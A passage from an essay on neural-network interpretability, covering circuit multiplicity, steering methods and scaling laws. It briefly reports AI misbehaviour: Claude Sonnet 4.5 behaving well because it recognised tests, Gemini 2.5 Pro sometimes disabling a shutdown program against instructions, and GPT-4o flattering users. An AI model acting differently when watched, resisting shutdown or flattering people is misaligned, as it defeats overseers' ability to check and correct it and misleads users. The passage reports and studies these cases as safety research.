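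The mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights produced the right digits. It resembles Marta, who runs the boiler well but describes it wrongly. Researchers therefore can't find out a model's mechanism by prompting it to explain itself.

Because the model's own units are too hard to read, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute with more readable features to imitate them. They traced the path through the substitute, then checked parts of the result by interfering with the original model. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

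The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took another approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. In one test, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. They found that one unit detects quotation marks, another records whether the mark is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text. Circuits for such tasks were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But sparse models need far more computing power to perform as well, and a clear circuit in a sparse model doesn't show how an ordinary model does the task.

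### Donkey Kong transistors

Taking a system apart can give a misleading account of it, even with perfect data. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, and had it run three video games, which they treated as its behaviours. Then they applied standard methods of brain research to the chip, as if nobody knew how it worked.

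"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment in which each of a chip's 3,510 transistors was disabled in turn. Disabling some of them stopped all three games the chip was tested on, disabling others made no difference, and disabling a few stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like that might call them *Donkey Kong* cells. But these transistors were switches doing simple jobs that only that game happened to need. Engineers already knew the correct account of the chip, with its registers and its circuit for adding, and the neuroscience methods did not recover it.

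The experiment shows that removing a part reveals whether the system needs it, but not what it does. Nanda and colleagues went further by replacing units with formulas. If someone claims that a part multiplies two cosines, replacing it with something that does exactly that tests the claim much better than removing it.

Some methods find structure even where there is none. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the usual statistics picked out places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one, researchers gave sentences from film reviews to a language model that had random weights and had learned nothing. A simple program could still tell from the model's internal activity, better than by guessing, whether a review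 was favourable, because random weights pass on traces of the words. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a copy of the network with scrambled weights, and trusting only findings that don't also appear in the scrambled copy.

### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

If understanding means grasping the one correct account, there must be exactly one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether exactly one mechanism meets the field's own criteria. They used networks small enough to check every possibility, on tasks such as XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on.

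An invented example shows how two accounts can fit one network. Suppose it has two units, and answers yes when their total activity is above 8:

| Inputs that are on | First unit | Second unit | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 | no |
| One | 5 | 5 | 10 | yes |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 6 | no |

Ida counts a unit as on if its activity is above 2. She reads the first unit as "at least one input is on" and the second as "not both inputs are on", so the network outputs yes when both units are on. Omar counts a unit as on only if its activity is above 5.5. He reads the first unit as "both inputs are on" and the second as "neither input is on", so the network outputs yes when both units are off. Both accounts are correct for every row, though they describe different reasoning.

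An experiment can decide between Ida's and Omar's explanations. With no inputs on, we raise the first unit's activity from 0 to 5, its value when one input is on. The total becomes 11, so the network answers yes. Ida expects this because she counts both units as on. Omar expects no change because he counts the first unit as still off.

But Méloux and colleagues found that such experiments don't always single out one algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activity between inputs, as in the experiment with Ida and Omar. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different places in all. The researchers also started from the network instead of an algorithm, and found 85 parts that could each compute XOR alone. Each part had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total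 of 45,543 explanations.

The median number of explanations found by the second method rose with network size, from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

Maxwell also had too many mechanisms to choose from, but nobody could look inside the aether. Méloux and colleagues could look at everything in their networks and still had too many explanations, so more measurement of the same kind would not have removed the surplus.

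### Is the surplus real?

Some of the surplus may come from the way researchers search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" comes D. They used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits, with common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits looked different depending on how common the words were, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the models do the same computation whether the words are common or rare, and that the search method picks one of many equivalent descriptions of it.

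Other recent results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different but equally defensible analysis choices produced different circuits, which were not interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that, under certain conditions, a large network must contain several circuits for the same task that have little in common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that, in ordinary language models answering questions, alternative groups of units were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

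A representationalist can accept many of these alternatives. If an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and either can move the rudder, an engineer who describes only one has left something out, and the correct account mentions both. The same is true of a network with two circuits that can each do the job. Ida and Omar are harder to reconcile, because they disagree about what the same two units do. The best answer is that the table is the correct account and both of them simplified it. That answer is enough for a network with two units, but the complete table for a network with billions of weights is as hard to understand as the network itself, so people have to simplify and then face the same choice as Ida and Omar.

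Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for a single true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without asking which level is the real one. This is good advice about levels, but it doesn't address what Méloux and colleagues found, because their competing explanations are at the same level and serve the same purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention the option of accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network well. Boltzmann would have accepted this option, since he allowed that two different theories could be equally correct.

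### Ranking the explanations

Representationalists can also rank competing explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point to two research teams whose explanations of the same kind of network both seemed valid but contradicted each other. The paper proposes judging such rivals by the qualities philosophers of science have long looked for in theories. A good explanation is simple, accounts for many facts together, predicts things nobody had yet observed, and is hard to vary, meaning one can't easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these virtues as signs of truth, not just as conveniences.

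One method turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof about it. Running all 12,769 sums proves how accurate the adding network is, but requires no understanding. A good explanation in terms of dials should allow a much shorter proof that guarantees nearly the same accuracy. Jason Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations closer to how a network actually works led to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. Nobody yet knows how to do this for large models.

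These virtues will eliminate many bad explanations, but probably not all the rivals. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra part is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so any virtue that treats the two sides alike will rank them equally.

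It is also unclear why the simpler account of a network should be the true one. Training rewards correct answers but doesn't usually reward mechanisms that people find simple. Researchers sometimes have a partial reason to expect a compact mechanism. Nanda and colleagues' training procedure, for example, penalised large weights, and the dials needed smaller weights than memorising the sums. A ranking would be more convincing if researchers could give such a reason for each virtue they rely on.

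### Picturing a mechanism in many dimensions

Even if researchers agreed on a mechanism, people might not be able to picture it. The adding network represents each number by 128 values, a point in a 128-dimensional space that nobody can visualise. But the output depends on only ten directions in the network's activity, two for each of five dials, and each pair gives a flat circle. One can draw the dials on a sheet of paper and follow a sum with a finger, as Jonas follows the water on his diagram.

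These dials don't physically exist in the computer. A description in space and time, such as Schrödinger wanted for atoms, would track electric charges moving through a chip, and wouldn't make the addition intelligible. The drawing of the dials is a picture in Boltzmann's sense. It preserves how the steps depend on one another without resembling anything in the machine.

Being able to draw a mechanism may depend on finding the right coordinates. Networks can also learn to multiply numbers and give the remainder, and for some time their method looked much messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of mathematical tools suited to addition. For remainders after division by 13, the numbers 1 to 12 can be placed on a clock in the order of the powers of 2, starting with 1 at 12 o'clock, then 2, 4, 8, then 3 (because 16 leaves 3), and so on. Multiplying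 two numbers then means adding their hours. The number 5 is at 9 o'clock and 6 is at 5 o'clock, which gives 14, or 2 o'clock, where 4 stands. This is correct, because 5 times 6 is 30, which leaves 4. In the corresponding coordinates, the multiplication in the same, unchanged network turned out to be addition on dials, which people could follow.

Large models may not reduce to a few flat circles, and drawings of them in two or three dimensions can be misleading. On paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, and a third cannot be at right angles to both. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually within about 2 degrees of a right angle. Such a space therefore has room for far more than 1,000 features that hardly interfere with one another, and many researchers think language models store so many features this way. Someone who pictured the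 features as arrows would expect them to interfere.

The number of parts is probably a greater obstacle than the number of dimensions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. A person can follow about five, and a language model may have millions of features. For Strevens, understanding requires grasping an explanation, not just possessing it. Someone could therefore have a complete and correct map of a language model without understanding the whole, although they could look up how it adds 36 and 59.

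## Is it enough to be able to predict and steer a neural network?

People can often predict what a neural network will do, and change it, without knowing what each of its parts does. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges its methods by how well they do on measurable tasks. The team calls this approach pragmatic. Researchers who still want a full account of how networks work call their goal ambitious. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes the field as split into these two camps.

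### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to zero. But the model had become good at recognising tests, so the result showed little about how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that correlated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

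The DeepMind team mentions another possible explanation for the result but thinks it unlikely. The direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. Ruling this out completely would probably require learning more about what the direction does inside the model.

The team also drew on its own disappointing work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that people can name each feature. The team got better at reproducing the original activity but could not say what the improvement was good for. It learned more by trying to use the features. For example, it had expected a detector built from readable features to stay more accurate on unfamiliar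 data than an ordinary one, but this was largely false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs of whether a model has stored any facts about a given person.

The team sometimes investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time.

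Potts (2025) defends interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but describes a similar case. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an absurd degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did this without finding a circuit for flattery.

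### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, whose sparse language models had unusually small circuits, argues that researchers should keep seeking full understanding. One of his reasons is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model may pass every honesty test because it is honest, or because it has worked out that lying would not benefit it yet. Gao compares testing behaviour to finding a bug with a few print statements, and mechanistic work to using a debugger, which often shows programmers that several of their assumptions were wrong.

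His other reason is that future models will differ from present ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing that it is about to stop working. Someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it runs again has no idea how long the fix will last. Gao adds that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding with tests like the one in which Nanda and colleagues replaced units with formulas. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

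One reply to Gao was that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out interference from the rest of the network. And if rough answers are enough, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. Engineers can trace faults in an aircraft without holding the whole aircraft in mind because its designers kept its systems largely separate. But when researchers remove one part of a language model, other parts sometimes take over its function.

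"Pragmatic" here refers to a research strategy. Someone can believe that understanding a network means knowing its mechanism, conclude that nobody will find the whole mechanism soon, and work on steering in the meantime. The DeepMind team seems to hold roughly this view, since it describes the work on Claude as control rather than understanding. By Boltzmann's definition, good enough control would count as understanding. But Gao's reason for wanting the mechanism, that people will then know what to do when conditions change, would have appealed to Boltzmann.

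In 2026 a critic objected that the pragmatic programme will crowd out understanding. Looking inside a network takes more work than changing a prompt, but researchers who do it now have to get better results than prompting on the same task. The critic predicted that projects that teach people something about the network will not survive unless they also raise a score. The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace them to a particular part of the activity, and they may mention things that are not in it.

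The DeepMind team had already answered part of this objection. A task can itself test understanding, as when one group trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and another has to find out what the goal is. This helps with discoveries that somebody can think of a test for but not with unexpected ones, and the team agrees that some researchers should go on following their curiosity.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

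Craver's practical argument for mechanisms was that knowing one gives people more control. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar claim on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers.

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a way to locate facts in a language model. Given a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers garble the model's internal version of the words "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activity a few layers at a time to see which layers make "Seattle" likely again. Meng's team used the average results to choose a layer for ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer.

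Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and tried to overwrite each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strongest. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. For other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening facts, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent.

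These numbers need careful reading because ROME's edits were on average more than 96 per cent successful at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also used short factual sentences and fairly small models. But the high success rate is itself surprising, because it means that an edit can overwrite a fact at almost any layer. The researchers suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what others have contributed. If so, a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

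A mechanist can fairly reply that tracing gives only a location, while a mechanism also includes what the parts do and how they are organised. Nanda and colleagues knew what the dials in their adding network did, and could predict what would happen when they removed one. The tracing result counts against the cruder idea that finding where a network stores something shows where to change it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour comes from. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. They chose the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch repeated the earlier researchers' simple edits, these heads did much better than heads picked at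 random. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each group, the random heads often did just as well, and both groups did about as well as retraining all the heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well alone, though none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

If they had stopped after the simple edits, they would have had what looked like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that successful steering identifies a way to control a behaviour, but that showing the model represents the concept at that location takes further evidence.

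### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts and two of Google's small open models. Each method had to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and make the model bring that concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got 0 for following the request got 0 overall, even if it was fluent and included the concept.

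One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the model's activity over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. The result is a direction that one can add to the model's activity as it writes. A linear probe is a direction trained to separate the two kinds of text. LoRA is a low-compute form of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing.

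| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Simply asking the model worked best, and the autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering, despite the effort researchers had spent on them. The linear probe is more relevant to the dispute about understanding, because it detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. When Wu and colleagues picked the autoencoder features that were best at detection, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly. Detection is also weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because a program that only counted the words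 in each text scored 0.914.

Autoencoders have done better in later tests. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the earlier results were poor partly because other language models had labelled the features automatically. They relabelled the features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on question-and-answer websites. With these labels, features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original test, though still not as well as prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches for each website and adjusted the strength of steering for each match. Their result shows that some features can steer a model well, but not how many concepts have such a feature. They call steering by features "controlled damage", because it disturbs a model that can already follow instructions.

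Feature labels can still be unreliable. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found features whose automatic descriptions matched neither the texts that activated them nor their effects in steering. It also found five different features for coffee in a single layer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a notable gap between how easily people can interpret a feature and how useful it is for steering.

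*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the direction that best causes it. For the format of the model's output, a single direction did both. In another case the angle was about 93 degrees, so the two directions were about as unrelated as randomly chosen ones usually are. Researchers therefore can't assume that a direction that detects a behaviour well will also control it.

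As of late 2026, neither camp has won the argument. Trained adjustments still steer models better. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the smaller of the two models, and a shift adapter, which is simpler, scored 0.867. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) presents it as an open question whether people can control a model's behaviour systematically and predictably. Some researchers want to avoid choosing between the two programmes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models to be readable from the start, and they report that larger ones became more readable. They work for a company that develops such models. Their method doesn't help us understand networks that already exist.

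### Laws that leave out the single weights

Both camps study trained networks. Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics", a theory of how training produces these networks. It would describe totals and averages, much as one can reason about a gas's pressure without tracking individual molecules. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own programme to physics.

Some of its results already meet de Regt's qualitative criterion. If one multiplies a network's output by 30 before training, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a great deal, so training can fit the data while hardly moving the weights. If one multiplies it by 0.1, the weights have to move a long way, and in doing so they adapt to patterns in the data. One can see this without calculating anything, and experiments show the same thing. Simon and colleagues call the first kind of training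 lazy and the second rich.

Another result concerns the size of the training steps. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape in which height is the network's error. Near the bottom of a valley, each step multiplies the network's position relative to the lowest point by (1 − *ηs*), where *η* is the step size and *s*, the sharpness, measures how strongly the valley curves. With *η* = 0.1 and *s* = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step crosses to the other side but lands half as far from the bottom. With *s* = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands farther up the opposite side. The boundary between these two cases is *s* = 2/*η*, which is 20 here.

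When networks train on all their data at every step, the sharpness typically rises until it reaches this boundary, at about 2/*η*, and then stays there as training continues. It stops rising because, once the network starts to bounce from side to side, the bouncing pushes it towards flatter regions of the loss. Someone who understands this can predict that halving the step size will double the final sharpness, without ever looking at the network's individual weights. It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place, at least for realistic networks.

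### What happens when a model doubles in size?

The best-known laws of this kind relate a model's size to its average error. For language models the usual measure of error is the loss. If the model gave the next token (a word or part of a word) a probability *p*, the loss for that token is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the average loss of more than 400 language models, and in 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected its values. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, the corrected version is approximately

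loss = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366.

The 1.82 is what would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. A model with a billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, has a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35, or 2.53. Doubling *N* multiplies the middle term by 2^(−0.348), which is 0.786, and leaves the rest unchanged:

| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
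|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 2.45 |
| 4 billion | 20 billion | 2.39 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 2.37 |

The first doubling removes about a fifth of the error due to the model's limited size, but only 3 per cent of the total. The model's average uncertainty falls from the equivalent of a choice among 12.6 equally likely tokens to a choice among 11.6. One can also see from the formula, without calculating anything, that each further doubling will help less and that a bigger model can't make up for a shortage of text.

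The values differ for other data and other kinds of model. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents. The formula is therefore more like the gas law before anyone had explained it by molecules. By the qualitative criterion, its users have some understanding of how the average loss depends on size, but a physicist would expect there to be more to understand. Simon and colleagues also caution that most measurable large-scale quantities in a network don't seem to follow any simple law.

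### Averages and particular failures

The comparison with a gas fails because people want to know different things about a language model. The pressure of a gas is usually enough, since nobody needs to know where a particular molecule will be, but people care a great deal about a language model's particular answers. Suppose a new model is much worse than the old one on 1 per cent of texts, where its loss is higher by 1. This raises the average loss by only 0.01, and doubling the model from one to two billion weights lowers the average by nearly eight times as much.

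Abilities can also appear suddenly while the average loss improves smoothly. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. At a probability of 0.8 it completes the task about 1 per cent of the time, at 0.9 about 12 per cent, and at 0.99 about 82 per cent. Someone who knew the probability for each token could predict this, but the scaling law gives only the average loss over all kinds of text, which isn't enough to work out the probability for this task.

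Some systems may have no shortcut for predicting what they will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it or do a computation that takes at least as long. He illustrates this with rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule determines each row from the one above. Some questions about these rows do have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above was black. If the first row has a single black cell, every row is symmetrical, so the middle cell's neighbours always match and the middle cell is white in every later row. We therefore know its colour in the millionth row without working out the rows in between.

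Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell is black if exactly one of two conditions held in the previous row: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The middle column starts black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and looks random from then on. Wolfram suspects that finding the middle cell's colour in a distant row takes about as much work as running the rule up to that row.

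Rule 30 is an awkward case for the pragmatic account. Someone who has learned it knows the whole mechanism and can draw it on squared paper, but can't foresee the middle column without exact calculation. A representationalist can say this person understands the system completely, while De Regt would have to say they understand it only in part. They can see, for instance, that the pattern grows by one cell on each side in every row and that its outermost cells are always black. De Regt's conclusion seems acceptable, since people who know Rule 30 still find it puzzling.

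A language model that writes out its reasoning can work through Rule 30 step by step. If it does so correctly, predicting its answer is as hard as predicting Rule 30, so no theory of language models could offer a shortcut to everything they might write. It may still be possible to predict whether a model will follow instructions or lie, just as it is easy to predict the black cells at the edge of Rule 30 but not the cells in the middle.

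### Conditions that nobody tested

Boltzmann's disturbance condition is a harder test of predictive skill than any of these tasks, because it requires predicting what happens in circumstances that nobody prepared for. For example, ROME rewrites single facts almost perfectly, but *ALOE* (2026) reports that after a long series of edits to two Llama models, ROME and two other methods had lost almost all their effect on a standard set of facts. Presumably the later edits disturb weights that earlier ones relied on. Someone who had only tested single edits would have had no reason to expect this.

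Scaling laws have failed in a similar way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to many small language models and concluded that, with ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens, and used about as much computing. The Kaplan group's curves fitted their experiments well. The error came partly from how they had set up the training of the small models, and nothing in the formula showed that this mattered.

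Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be explicit about where it stops applying, as physics is. Boltzmann knew roughly at what temperatures his rigid dumbbell model would fail, because he had an idea of why it worked. Current scaling laws don't specify their limits, so users discover them only when predictions fail.

For the safety of language models, the most important untested condition is real use. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal this. Potts expects behavioural tests to fail eventually, as models work in situations where more is at stake and people try harder to exploit them. He would rely on such tests for now and invest in interpretability for when they stop working. The work on Claude suggests that this has partly happened already, since the ordinary tests had stopped giving useful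 results. Anthropic's researchers got a useful result by changing the model's internal activity, with only a rough idea of what they were changing.
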